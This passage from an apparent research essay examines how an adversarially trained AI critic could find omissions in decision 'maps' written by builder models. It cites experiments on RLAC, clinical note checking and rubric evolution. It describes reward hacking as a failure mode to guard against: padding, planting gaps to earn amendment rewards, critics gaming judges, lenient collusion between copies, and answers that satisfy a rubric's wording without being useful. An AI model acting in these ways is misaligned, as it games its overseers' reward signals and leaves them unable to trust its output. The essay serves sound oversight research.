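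If reviewers are better at removing entries than adding them, repeated review may shorten a list without filling its gaps. Chen and colleagues describe a school testing system in which models wrote answer keys and then reviewed them. A model that graded the results counted 316 omissions and 33 wrong inclusions among the faulty keys. The grader repeated only a quarter of its failing verdicts on such questions, so these counts show at most that omissions were more common.

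### What reasoning repaired

In these experiments, the models had to produce the list in one go, with no reasoning beforehand. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.1's score for listing words that satisfy a rule rose from 0.67 to 0.98, about as high as its judging score, and Claude Opus 4.8's rose from 0.88 to 0.96. A model that can reason first can apply the rule to each word in turn.

The benefit was less reliable where there was no simple rule to apply. Chen and colleagues also had the models write tests for programs from a description of what each program should do, then measured how well the tests separated correct programs from incorrect ones. Reasoning raised Opus 4.8's score from 0.65 to 0.86, but GPT-5.1 didn't improve. They did not try reasoning on the word meanings. Of all the tasks, that one most closely resembles finding considerations, because no rule generates the complete set.

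For a map, this suggests giving the critic rules wherever possible. A critic has no set procedure for answering "What else matters?", but it can work through a grid. In the flood example, the grid could combine the two options with four groups (home owners, renters, shopkeepers and taxpayers) and three periods (construction, the first 20 years and afterwards). That makes 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 questions of the form "how would this option affect this group in this period?" One of them is how the barrier would affect taxpayers after year 20, which leads fairly directly to upkeep. The grid would still not lead the critic to the option of protecting the centre and moving the outskirts, because it covers only the two original options.

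### Why nobody can certify that a map is complete

Better critics would find more omissions, but they still couldn't prove that none remain. Suppose a critic proposes thirty considerations before running out of ideas, and a judge that is never wrong identifies which ones belong on the map. After the critic adds those, the map could still be missing considerations that the critic never proposed.

Two cities could have complete maps that agree about all thirty considerations the critic raised but differ about one it did not, such as whether the barrier would stop fish from swimming upstream to spawn. The judge would give the same thirty answers in both cities, so nothing the critic has learned would show which city it is in or whether its map is complete. To find out, it would have to check everything that might conceivably belong on the map, or get the number of considerations from another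 source. Even that number would show only that something is missing, and the critic would still have to identify the effect on fish.

Unlike an omission, a false row is already on the map, and one question to the judge exposes it. This is why Chen and colleagues call omissions "witness-poor". Their argument applies to people as much as to models. It rules out a guarantee that the map is complete, but a critic could still be useful by finding particular omissions.

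### Why listing helped in one study and failed in another

If models judge better than they list, an obvious remedy is to let them list carelessly and then judge the results. Chen and colleagues tried this. A model produced ten varied lists, they pooled the lists, and the same model decided which entries to keep. The final lists were no better overall than a single attempt. For the 14-billion-parameter model, F1 was 0.21 after filtering and 0.19 without it, and three other models did slightly worse with filtering. (The paper labels these results as coming from the word-rule task, but the baseline scores look like those from the task on word meanings.)

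That approach is much like the clinical pipeline, which also lists and then checks, but the outcomes differed, partly because the lists came from different sources. The clinical model could work through a transcript, and in a test on consultations written for the purpose, its lists recovered 646 of the 650 facts that human authors had recorded. Chen and colleagues' models had to think of the candidates themselves, and ten lists together never contained more than 55% of the right answers.

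The checks also differed. Looking for an allergy in a note means comparing one text with another, while deciding whether a word can have a certain meaning means judging a borderline case, and the model's own suggestions include many such cases.

A critic of maps falls somewhere between the two. It can extract considerations from the source file much as the clinical model extracted facts, but some of the most valuable omitted considerations won't be in the file. Once it has a list of considerations, checking which ones appear on the map should be fairly easy. Deciding whether one belongs there is harder, and the hybrid leaves that to the judge.

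The critic can't report a consideration that isn't on its list. If the list contains a share L of the material considerations missing from the map, and the critic correctly reports a share D of those, its recall is L × D. If L were 55%, as in the best of the pooled lists, and D were 39.7%, the pipeline's rate for critical facts, recall would be about 22%. Nobody has tested whether either rate carries over to maps, and stronger models with time to reason should do better, but the critic could realistically miss most material omissions. How much that would weaken the builders' reason to search depends on the penalties they face.

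### List first, then check

These results suggest a procedure for the critic:

1. Before seeing the map, it reads the question and the sources and lists the considerations it finds, with a supporting passage for each.
2. It adds considerations that the sources don't mention, using a grid of options, groups and periods.
3. It merges duplicates and grades how material each consideration would be, following a written rubric.
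4. It opens the map and decides for each item whether the map contains it fully, partly or not at all, naming the row.
5. It files a charge for each highly graded item that is absent.
6. It goes through the map row by row, comparing each entry with its source, to find misrepresented considerations.

On the flood map, part of the critic's working might look like this:

| Item on the critic's list | Grade | On the map? | Action |
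|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of each option over 20 years | High | Yes, row 3 | None |
| Upkeep of the barrier after year 20 | High | No | Charge as missing |
| Renters' objections to leaving | High | Partly: row 5 attributes them to home owners | Charge as misrepresented |
| Closure of a riverside car park for two weekends | Low | No | None |

The critic writes its list before reading the map so that the map doesn't influence the list. After reading seven rows about a barrier and a set of payments, it might be less likely to consider other options. This precaution may not matter, because the single-call method in the clinical study had access to the note while it listed facts, and it caught more omissions than the pipeline did.

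The rubric in step 3 has better support. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of the same facts without a rubric, the models' agreement was 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a written rubric, agreement between two graders was 0.66. The models and the facts also changed, so the comparison isn't exact, but the difference is large. The grades may still be too high. A physician on the research team looked at ten facts that the pipeline had graded critical and at first agreed about only one, although all ten seemed medically relevant.

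The critic also needs a high bar for importance in step 5. When the researchers let the pipeline flag notes for missing moderately important facts as well as critical ones, it caught 59.0% of omissions but wrongly flagged 35.7% of intact notes. Good notes and good maps both leave out many things that are true and somewhat relevant.

### How many moral considerations models think of

The results so far concern facts, words and code. On moral questions, models seem to produce fairly complete lists if someone asks them for a list. *MoReBench*, a collection of ethical dilemmas from 2025, comes with rubrics in which philosophers set out the points that a good analysis should cover. Models that simply answered the dilemmas missed many of these points. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, instead asked models to write rubrics of their own for 100 of the dilemmas, and a language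 model judged how much of each human rubric the new one contained:

| Model | Share of human rubric in the model's ordinary answer | Share in the model's own rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models contain more information about what matters morally than appears in their answers. This supports having the critic write a list first. It also suggests that builders will leave fewer gaps if they draft a list instead of an essay.

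The exact percentages may be unreliable, because Mistral 7B, a small and fairly old model, wrote rubrics that matched the philosophers' better than Gemini 2.5 Pro's did. Either listing moral considerations is so easy that a model's ability hardly matters, or the judge gave credit for broad points that only resembled the human ones. For example, "Consider the interests of everyone affected" overlaps with almost any point about a particular group, but a reader of the flood map would not learn from it that renters object to leaving.

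In a stricter comparison of models and philosophers, Zhu and Lazar counted a point as unique to one side only if neither a measure of textual similarity nor a second language model found it on the other side. Across 100 dilemmas and 11 models, they found 5,748 points that only a model had made and 2,542 that only a philosopher had made. GPT-5.4 missed the fewest of the philosophers' points but still left out 167, or between one and two per dilemma. Zhu and Lazar had chosen these dilemmas because the philosophers' rubrics seemed to contain unusually many unique points, so a typical dilemma would probably have fewer. A point that only a model makes also isn't necessarily worth making.

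A philosopher's rubric is therefore an incomplete reference too. A critic trained to reproduce such rubrics would learn to ignore considerations that the philosophers overlooked.

Counting the values in a text gives an even weaker test of completeness. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared debates by people and by AI systems on 60 topics, using a standard set of ten broad values such as security, tradition and benevolence. The AI debates appealed to at least as many of the ten values as the human debates. But individual speeches by AI systems were spread over more values than speeches by people, which concentrated on a few.

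Li and colleagues measure this spread with entropy, H = −Σ P(v) log P(v), where P(v) is the share of a speech's appeals that go to value v. With natural logarithms, entropy is 0.69 for a speech that divides its appeals equally between two values and 2.30 for one that divides them equally among all ten. High entropy doesn't make a speech better or worse. In a map, it might mean that the builders have touched on every value without saying which ones matter most to the decision.

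The flood map shows why covering a broad range of values is not enough. Its rows on flood protection already cover security, and its rows on costs and jobs cover prosperity. Adding upkeep wouldn't bring in a new value, but it would change which option is cheaper. A critic that checked only for missing values would miss this omission.

### Estimating how much remains unseen

Nobody can certify that a list of considerations is complete, but two critics can be used to roughly estimate how much they both missed. The method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, researchers catch some, mark and release them, then check what share of a later catch is marked.

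Suppose one critic finds 12 faults in a map and another, working separately, finds 10, with 6 in common. The second critic found 6 of the first critic's 12, which suggests that it finds about half of all faults. Since it found 10, there should be about 20 in total. In general, if the critics find n₁ and n₂ faults and m of them are the same, the estimate is

N = n₁ · n₂ / m = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the critics have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different faults, so about 4 remain unseen.

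With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. If the critics had shared 5 faults instead of 6, the estimate would have been 24 faults, with 7 unseen, and if they had shared 7, it would have been about 17, with 2 unseen. The judge also has to recognise when two charges describe the same fault in different words, and to exclude false charges. Two critics will rarely make the same false charge, so false charges tend to increase n₁ and n₂ but not m, which makes the estimate too high.

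A more serious problem is that the method assumes the critics' misses are independent. Suppose the map has 30 faults, 10 of which neither critic can notice. The critics would find 12 and 10 of the remaining 20, with 6 in common, as before. The estimate would still be 20, but 14 faults would be unseen instead of 4.

This can happen even when each critic has some chance of finding every fault. Suppose 10 of the 30 faults are easy, and each critic finds any one of them with probability 0.9, while the other 20 are hard, with a probability of 0.15. Each critic then finds 9 + 3 = 12 faults on average, and the two have about 8.1 easy faults and 0.45 hard ones in common. The estimate is 144/8.55, or about 17, little more than half the true number. It is low because both critics tend to find the same easy faults, and this overlap makes the map look nearly finished.

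The clinical study allows a check on real data. In Fox and colleagues' benchmark of 112 consultations, both methods flagged the same 52, the single call alone flagged 25, the pipeline alone flagged 7, and 28 went unflagged. Multiplying the methods' totals and dividing by the overlap gives 77 × 59 / 52, or an estimate of about 87 consultations with an omission. The methods found 84 between them, which suggests that they missed only about 3. If every consultation in the benchmark had at least one planted omission, they actually missed 28.

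The two methods used the same judge model, which may explain some of this overlap. Sampling one model repeatedly doesn't produce independent critics. In Chen and colleagues' listing experiment, the 14-billion-parameter model found about 40% of the right answers in a single attempt. Ten independent attempts at that rate would together have found more than 99% (1 − 0.6¹⁰), but the model's ten attempts found 52%. The comparison is slightly inexact because the ten attempts used a more random setting than the single one, but that can't account for most of the difference.

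Models from another developer may share some of these weaknesses. When Fox and colleagues repeated two of their judge designs with a Gemini model, it scored above 0.95 on added or altered content but only 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. It did no better than guessing when the missing fact still appeared under another heading. A version of the pipeline with a Gemini model as the checker did somewhat better on those cases, at 0.64, but not well enough to flag any of them.

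A human critic might be a more independent second reader. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted faults, but caught omissions about as often as other errors. The task was different, so this is only a hint that people and models miss different things. Residents of the district would also know things about it that aren't in the city's file.

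The way critics are rewarded can instead make the estimate too high. If two critics must share the reward for a fault they both report, each has an incentive to look where the other won't, so they find fewer faults in common. The same happens if the designer tells one critic to examine costs and the other to examine the effects on residents. To get a usable estimate, the designer should show both critics the whole map and, at least for that round, give each the full reward even for faults they both report.

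A designer could also measure a critic's recall by deleting known rows, as in training by deletion. If the critic restores 6 of 10 deleted rows, its recall is about 60%, and the 12 real faults it has found suggest a total of about 20. But a builder thought of the deleted rows, so they are probably easier to find than the real omissions. This estimate will therefore tend to be too low, like the one from two similar critics. A map that includes either estimate should present it as a minimum, such as "at least four further faults are likely".

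## Training builders and critic against each other

A critic that practises on deleted rows works with fixed maps. If the builders also learn from its charges, the maps keep changing, and each side adapts to the other. Researchers have tried this kind of training with models that write biographies and computer code, but apparently not with map builders.

### The RLAC loop

The closest tested mechanism comes from *RLAC* (2025), whose name stands for reinforcement learning with adversarial critic. It trains a generator, which writes, together with a critic, which names one requirement that the text probably fails. For biographies, a round of training works like this:

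1. The generator writes ten biographies of the same person.
2. For each biography, the critic names a claim it considers false and the sentence that contains it.
3. An outside validator confirms that the claim appears in that sentence, then checks it against Wikipedia.
4. If the claim is false, the critic gets 1 and the generator gets 0. If the claim is true, the generator gets 1 and the critic gets 0.
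5. The generator learns to prefer texts like those that passed over texts like those that failed. The critic learns in the same way from the claims that the validator confirmed as false and those it rejected.

Unlike in CriticGPT's training, one side's gain is the other's loss.

To see why one claim per text can be enough, let a be a text and c a requirement, such as that a particular claim is true. Let R(a, c) be 1 if the text meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. A text is fully correct only if R is 1 for every requirement, which is the same as saying that the lowest R is 1. The objective is therefore

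max over generators, min over critics, of the average R(a, c)

The critic looks for the requirement that makes R lowest, and the generator tries to write texts that pass even that requirement. A single failure proves that a text isn't fully correct. If one of 27 claims in a biography is false, a critic that always identifies the false claim reduces the number of checks from 27 to one. A critic that sometimes misses it will let some faulty texts pass.

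This objective would need a change to work for maps. A biography can be free of errors, but every map leaves something out, so a perfect critic would always win. The builders would get 0 whether they omitted the car park closure or upkeep, so they would have no reason to prefer the better map. The hybrid avoids this because the builders' loss depends on how material each fault is.

### What the biography test leaves out

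These are the results for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. FactTune-FS is a method that checks every claim, and ArmoRM is a reward model that scores the whole text without checking any:

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Factual precision | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.51 | 11.97 | 0.653 | – |
| ArmoRM | 23.31 | 8.92 | 0.723 | – |
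| FactTune-FS | 25.10 | 3.84 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.33 | 3.03 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC used 5.7 times fewer checks than FactTune-FS. This result is more convincing than its lead in precision, which is small and comes from a test on only 50 people.

Factual precision is the share of the stated facts that are correct, so leaving a fact out doesn't lower the score. A biography of Einstein that never mentioned relativity could score a perfect 1. RLAC's texts contained slightly fewer correct facts than those from exhaustive checking, though with a smaller model they contained slightly more (21.58 against 20.65). The critic also could not object to an omission, because the validator accepted only claims that appeared in the text.

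The tests on code are closer to finding omissions in a map. A program that crashes on an empty list has left out a case, and the critic has to think of that case. The critic proposes an input, the validator runs both the program and a reference solution on it, and the critic wins if the outputs differ. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter coding model, RLAC raised the average score on a group of coding tests from 50.8 to 53.2. A method that ran a prepared set of tests on every program reached 52.3. It ran about 7.86 million test cases during training, compared with 192,000 for RLAC.

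Running the code shows whether the critic is right. A map can't be checked this way, because there is no reference map of the city's decision to compare with the builders' version. The loop also depends heavily on its validator. When the researchers replaced the biography validator's verdicts with random ones, precision ended at 0.607, below the model's 0.619 before training.

### What could replace the validator

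Part of the critic's charge about upkeep is still factual, because the city's accounts show whether the barrier would cost 6 million a year to maintain. Whether a reader should care about that cost is a judgement, and a model would probably have to make most of those judgements during training.

*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in medical, scientific and creative writing. One model answers questions and proposes new criteria for grading the answers. A frozen copy of the original model removes criteria that contain errors or unsupported requirements, or that repeat other criteria. The model then gets a higher reward for criteria that distinguish between its answers, and for sets of criteria that rank the answers as other sets do.

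When people audited the final criteria for 20 medical questions, they found 5% invalid, compared with 39% without the frozen copy. A similar filter could probably remove many bad charges before they reached the judge. But most of the invalid criteria had fairly plain faults, such as factual errors and repetition. Guan and colleagues also point out that agreement between sets of criteria doesn't show that they are correct. Several critics might agree that construction jobs deserve a low weight simply because the critics come from similar models.

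A written rubric is another possible substitute, but builders could learn to satisfy its wording. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) had a strong model attack rubrics written by other models. It composed answers that scored well whether or not they were honest. Giving the rubric writers explicit safety guidance did not eliminate this weakness. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes a partial repair. An adversary writes an answer that meets as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible. If that answer beats an honest one, a model rewrites the question and the rubric. A designer could test a rubric for maps this way before training, though the repaired rubric may have new loopholes.

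The most plausible substitute would combine source documents to settle the facts, a frozen model to judge how material each fault is, and people to recheck a sample of the model's rulings. This would still be a much weaker check than running a program.

### Why a critic trained once goes stale

As builders improve, they make different mistakes. Early flood maps might often omit long-term costs such as upkeep. Once the builders have learned to include these costs, a critic that keeps checking for them will find nothing missing, even if the maps still leave out renters.

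The RLAC experiments show a similar pattern in code generation. A fixed critic's tests exposed real errors 42.3% of the time at first, but only 33.9% after three rounds, as new tests became small variations on earlier ones. A critic that trained alongside the generator stayed above 39%. The generator ended up slightly better with the trained critic, solving 93.3% of problems compared with 92.1% with the fixed one.

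For biographies, apparently with the smaller Qwen3-4B, precision was slightly higher with the fixed critic (0.825) than when the critic also trained (0.817). But the generator achieved this by writing less, and its texts had 17.77 correct facts instead of 21.58. This is a worrying precedent for maps, because the score improved while the texts lost useful content.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, found larger effects with agents that act in simulated environments. Their critic advises the agent after a first attempt and earns more the more the second attempt improves. The researchers compared a fixed critic with one that kept learning:

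| Task | No critic | Fixed critic | Critic that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 82.37 | 83.60 | 90.03 |
| Household tasks | 87.50 | 85.75 | 91.25 |
| Science experiments | 79.14 | 68.58 | 82.88 |
| Answering questions by searching | 33.25 | 40.25 | 47.25 |

On two of the four tasks, results were worse with a fixed critic than with no critic. However, the fixed critic seems to have had no training for the job, so the table doesn't show whether the harm came from that or from the critic becoming outdated as training went on.

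*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison, using creative writing and research reports. An actor model writes a response, a critic writes four critiques of it, and the actor revises the response once for each critique. A judge model reads the whole exchange and scores each critique from 1 to 10, based on whether it names a real weakness, whether the actor follows it, whether that aspect improves, and whether the revision still fits the original request. The actor then learns from pairs in which a judge preferred the revision to the first response.

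| Critic | Actor's writing score | Reference key points in its research reports |
|---|---|---|
| None (actor before training) | 72.33 | 71.9% |
| Much larger model, not trained as a critic | 75.41 | 73.5% |
| Trained once | 75.96 | 75.2% |
| Retrained over three rounds as the actor changed | 76.72 | 76.1% |

The last column comes closest to measuring omissions, and it rises by about four points. Most of that gain came from the critic that was trained only once. Retraining the critic added less than a point, and part of that may be because the actor in the last row also learned from fresh examples of its own writing in each round.

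Both systems reward the critic when the actor improves, so they support updating the critic but not giving the two sides opposing rewards. Kim and colleagues' reward could also distort a critic of maps. When they gave an 8-billion-parameter actor a larger critic's advice on a martial-arts story, the judge rated the advice more highly, but the actor followed less of it because it required coordinated changes throughout the story. A critic rewarded for advice the builders can follow might learn to mention upkeep, which takes one new row, and avoid proposing a third option that would change the whole map.

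Constantly updating the critic also causes problems. *AudioRSI* (2026), which trains models to reason about sound, notes that the same reasoning may then earn a different reward from one step to the next. It freezes the critic for a fixed period, then replaces it with a copy of the current model. Short periods make the reward unstable, and long ones let the critic fall behind the model. A designer of the hybrid could use the same schedule, but would need to update a separate critic instead of copying the builders, because a copy would share their blind spots.

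### Padding

Builders who lose reward for omissions can avoid the penalty by listing everything. Researchers have seen models do this under ordinary coverage rewards, without a critic. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model to cover lists of desired points when answering medical questions. Its answers became more complete, but also longer and less accurate, and a judge model preferred them to the untrained model's answers only 10.6% of the time. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) reports an extreme case with a model that uses chemistry software. When rewarded only for making the necessary requests to the software, the model made 18 requests per question where about three were needed. In 97% of cases it used up its allowance without answering.

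Ryu and colleagues tested a remedy that combines coverage with a measure of precision. They split each answer into sentences and counted a sentence only if it was correct and necessary. Sentences that made the same point shared the credit for it. The judge preferred the answers of the model trained with this reward 68.0% of the time. Those answers covered about as many points as before and were 2.6 times shorter.

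The same reward would discourage builders from padding a map. Suppose ten considerations matter and a seven-row map includes seven of them. Its recall is 0.7, its precision is 1, and its F1 score is 0.82. If the builders add 13 rows and only one is useful, recall rises to 0.8, so a reward for coverage alone would favour the longer map. But precision falls to 0.4, which lowers F1 to 0.53.

The drawback is that someone has to decide which rows are necessary. In Ryu and colleagues' tests, smaller models agreed only moderately with stronger models about necessity, though they agreed more closely about correctness. An unusual but important row might be lost because the judge thinks it is unnecessary.

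Checking only for truth would not prevent padding. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes a model that raised its scores for accuracy and detail by adding true but general statements with little bearing on the question. Rewarding relevance helped, but padding returned when the researchers weighted detail heavily.

A length limit is simpler, but it can remove useful rows along with the padding. Guan and colleagues penalised long answers, and human raters more often judged the competing systems' answers to be more complete. Builders may also respond to penalties by writing too little. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models avoided errors by giving short, uninformative answers, and one attempt to reward more detail gave the lowest accuracy on three tests. The limit therefore needs to leave room for every material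 row, but such a limit is hard to set for a new question.

### Planted gaps

If amendments earn reward, builders may leave gaps on purpose so that they can fill them later. Suppose an accepted amendment earns 1 point, conceding a charge deducts 0.5, and a missing row that nobody finds deducts 1 point of coverage. If the critic finds the gap 80% of the time, a builder who knows about upkeep earns 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 points more by leaving it out than by including it from the start. The critic also gets an easy charge, so neither side has a reason to stop.

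This remains a prediction for maps, but Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) report a related observation in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*. They trained a model to answer a question, argue against its own answer, rule on the argument and answer again. When they rewarded only the correctness of the final answer, the model increasingly gave up a right answer and later recovered it. That reward is the same whether or not the model's first answer was right.

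Their own reward also gives credit for the first answer. A model earns 2.4 points if both its answers are right and it judges the argument correctly. A model that starts with a wrong answer and corrects it earns at most 2.4, and usually 1.4, so it can't gain by deliberately getting its first answer wrong.

For maps, the simplest remedy is to calculate the coverage reward from the first draft and give builders nothing for repairing their own gaps. An amendment could then reduce a builder's loss but never produce a net gain. But builders would have less reason to write good amendments or to add something valuable they thought of only during the exchange. The judge would have to check each amendment and uphold the charge in full if the new row was poor.

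### Easy charges

A critic rewarded only for upheld charges will probably learn to make the charges its judge accepts most readily. RLAC partly builds in this preference by prompting the critic for the "most clearly verifiable" error in a biography. That makes sense when errors are checked against Wikipedia, but on a value question the most important omission may be one of the hardest to prove. Nobody has observed a critic of maps learning to favor easily accepted charges.

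If the critic can file only one charge, it may choose a minor fault over a serious one even when the reward depends on how material the fault is. Suppose a minor charge has a 90% chance of success and earns 1 point, while a serious one has a 30% chance and earns 3. If a rejected charge loses 0.5 points, the minor charge is worth 0.85 points on average and the serious one 0.55. The critic would file the minor charge, even though both are worth filing. Allowing several charges solves this but gives the judge more work.

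A critic may also learn which kinds of charge a particular judge tends to accept. Li and colleagues warn that their critic could similarly adapt to quirks of its scoring system. To discourage this, a panel with more time and better sources could review a random sample of rejected charges and reward the critic for those it should have won. That would be expensive, and rare corrections might have little effect on training.

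### Leniency between copies

If the builders and the critic are copies of one model, they might learn to challenge each other less. Abbasloo and Cheng say the characteristic failure of a model that argues against itself is "trivial agreement", in which the opposing side accepts the answer and the exchange adds nothing.

They guard against this by never training the model on its arguments against itself, so it gets no reward for softening them. The opposing side also isn't given the correct answer, so it can't identify when agreeing would be safe. These measures seem to have kept the opposition useful. Against eleven outside challengers, models trained this way gave up correct answers less often than models trained in ordinary ways, by 25 percentage points for one model family and 36 for another. When the researchers removed the content of the disagreement and the rewards tied to it, the models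 lost half to two thirds of the gain.

The hybrid needs a critic that learns, so it can't fully copy this remedy. Its opposed rewards should help, since a critic that stays silent about a fault gives up reward. Leniency between builders and critic therefore seems less likely than padding, though it becomes more likely if the judge is another copy of the same model. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of methods for learning from rewards, warns that when one model both writes and judges, its outputs may exploit its habits as a judge, raising scores without real improvement. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) tests for this by comparing the model's scores with human ratings as it revises an essay. A designer could do the same with a sample of maps and rulings.

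Bringing in new critics from other models would break up any settled pattern, but they take time to become useful. Early in the main RLAC test, precision fell from 0.653 to 0.641 because the critic hadn't yet learned to find obvious errors. A critic trained for a different partner may also help less. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, critics trained with two other actors raised the target actor's writing score by 2.29 and 2.75 points, while a critic trained with that actor raised it by 3.63.

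### A fading signal

Successful training leaves the critic with fewer faults to find. In RLAC, the generator learns by comparing texts that passed with texts that failed. If the critic finds no fault in any of the ten texts, the generator has no failed texts to compare with the others. Training had not reached that point after 16 rounds, since about 40% of the claims the trained critic disputed were still false.

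Guan and colleagues observed a milder version. Their system drops a criterion once every answer satisfies it, then looks for new ones. Over four passes through the training data, the share of stored criteria that were both valid and distinct from the others fell from 89% to 75%. Only about 5% were invalid at the end, so most of the 25% that fell short were repetitive.

One remedy is to give more reward for improvements to work that is already good. Li and colleagues do this for an improvement from score s₀ to s₁, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the reward

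ln((1 − s₀ + 0.1)/(1 − s₁ + 0.1))

An improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.288, while one from 0.10 to 0.15 earns only 0.051. Without this weighting, the shopping score fell from 90.03 to 86.69 and the science score from 82.88 to 78.55. The formula also magnifies small scoring errors near the top of the scale, and on a question of value nobody knows what a perfect score would be.

Another remedy is to supply new faults. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains one model to insert errors into correct reasoning and another to detect them, so the errors can become subtler as the detector improves. A third model could remove rows from good maps and earn reward when the critic misses the omission. Without a check on how much the removed rows mattered, it would probably learn to delete trivial ones that no critic should report.

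Testing a critic on maps with rows deliberately deleted can also show why it has begun to report few faults. If it still finds most of the deleted material rows but few faults in new maps, the builders have probably improved, at least on the kinds of omission that deletion can test. If it misses the deleted rows as well, it is failing and needs retraining or replacement.

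## How much of debate's honesty argument returns

When builders work alone, none of the honesty argument's premises hold, because nobody is there to find a flaw, benefit from finding it or show it to a judge. The number of premises a critic restores depends on the kind of flaw.

| Premise | Missing | Misweighted | Misrepresented |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critic can find the fault | Sometimes | Only as an inconsistency | Usually |
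| The critic gains by exposing it | Yes | A little | Yes |
| The judge can recognise it | Its absence, yes; its importance, partly | Rarely | Yes, if a source exists |
| The fault is harder to defend than to expose | Only once the critic has named it | No | Yes |

### The premises, fault by fault

Disputes about misrepresentation are the most like an ordinary debate. Language models are fairly good at noticing altered content, and checking the source can settle most disputes about it. The builders who wrote that home owners objected to leaving would have to explain why the survey shows that renters objected.

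A lie is also hard to defend because it has to fit everything else that is known. Irving and colleagues built a game in which two people look at a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about it before a judge who can't see it. In their example, the honest player points to the cat's green eye. The liar claims that it is a blade of grass, and the honest player replies that grass would show green above or below that spot. When Irving and colleagues played the game informally, they found it extremely difficult to lie, because each lie needed another to support it.

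An omission needs no such support. Builders who leave out upkeep don't have to make any claim about it, so the critic has no false statement to test against other facts. Once the critic has named upkeep, the fourth premise holds for the question of whether upkeep is missing, but much less for whether it is material.

The honesty argument is weakest for misweighting, because often no fact shows that a weight is wrong. Full debate has the same difficulty, so the hybrid loses little here.

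The premise about the opponent's gain is the easiest to restore, because the designer chooses the rewards. But the critic still has more reason than a debater to object to a sound map, because it can't earn anything by agreeing that the map is good. Irving and colleagues point out that both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to argue for something false.

### When leaving something out stops paying

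Suppose a builder knows of a consideration and would gain g by leaving it out. The gain might be the effort it saves, or the builder might favour one option for reasons that have nothing to do with its reward. The critic finds the omission with probability d, the judge upholds the charge with probability u, and the builder then loses L. Leaving the consideration out is worth g − d·u·L on average, so it fails to pay only when

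d × u × L > g

In the clinical study by Fox and colleagues, a single-call method flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and a pipeline flagged 24.6%. If we use these as detection rates and the judge upholds every correct charge (u = 1), the penalty has to exceed 2.7g at the higher rate and 4.1g at the lower one. If the judge upholds only 70% of correct charges, the penalty has to exceed 3.9g and 5.8g, respectively. These figures are only illustrative because the rates come from medicine, and a critic of maps could do better or worse.

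L is also the loss to one builder. If four builders split each penalty equally, the group must lose between 10.8g and 16.3g for each upheld charge, even if the judge never rejects a correct charge.

Penalties also fall on honest builders when the judge upholds a charge that is wrong. Let h be the chance that this happens to a builder who has left nothing out, and let d·u now be the whole chance that a builder who omits something is penalised. The condition becomes

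(d·u − h) × L > g

The next table applies this to three of the methods Fox and colleagues tried. It assumes the worst case for honest builders, in which the judge upholds every charge, right or wrong.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Intact notes flagged | Penalty must exceed | Honest builder's average loss at that penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call that lists facts first | 36.9% | 6.2% | 3.3g | 0.2g |
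| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 4.6g | 0.1g |
| Yes-or-no judge told to check completeness | 40.3% | 31.8% | 11.8g | 3.7g |

The yes-or-no judge finds the most omissions, but it would be a very poor critic because the penalty would need to be so large that honest builders lost, on average, nearly four times what a dishonest one could gain. A good judge would reject many of the false charges, so actual losses should be lower. But if a critic accuses good and bad maps equally often, and the judge can't tell the true charges from the false ones, no penalty is large enough.

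Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* reaches a related conclusion about courts and regulators. In its model, a party's fine depends on the evidence it presents, and the cost of producing that evidence depends on how the party behaved. The system deters misbehavior by making it cost more than good behavior, and finding the truth has no direct role. A designer could similarly reduce the penalty for builders who can show where they searched, provided that inventing such a record takes much more effort than producing it by searching.

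Average detection rates also make deterrence look stronger than it is. Suppose a critic finds half of all omissions 70% of the time and the other half 4% of the time. Its average is 37%, but a builder who can tell the two groups apart will leave out only considerations from the half that is harder to detect. The penalty would have to exceed 25g to deter those omissions. A gap this large is plausible, since the clinical pipeline caught none of the 57 omissions in which a note repeated the missing fact elsewhere.

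Deterrence works best against laziness, because the designer can estimate how much effort a search takes. If a builder has a hidden preference for the barrier, the designer doesn't know g and can't tell whether L is large enough. A builder who never thought of the renters gained nothing by leaving them out and made no choice that a penalty could deter, though a penalty may encourage that builder to search for longer next time.

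### What economists assume about interested parties

Economists have studied a similar problem. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) ask when someone who relies on information from people with a stake in a decision makes the same choice they would make with full information. In their model, the interested parties can withhold facts but can't successfully lie about them, because anything they report can be verified.

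A decision-maker can reach the full-information choice without a critic by assuming the worst about information that is withheld. If the city knows that barriers need upkeep and that the builders have the figure, it can assume the worst figure whenever they don't report one. The builders then do better to report any figure short of the worst. Only the worst figure stays hidden, and the city has already assumed it. But this requires the city to know what information is missing, and people who read a map usually don't.

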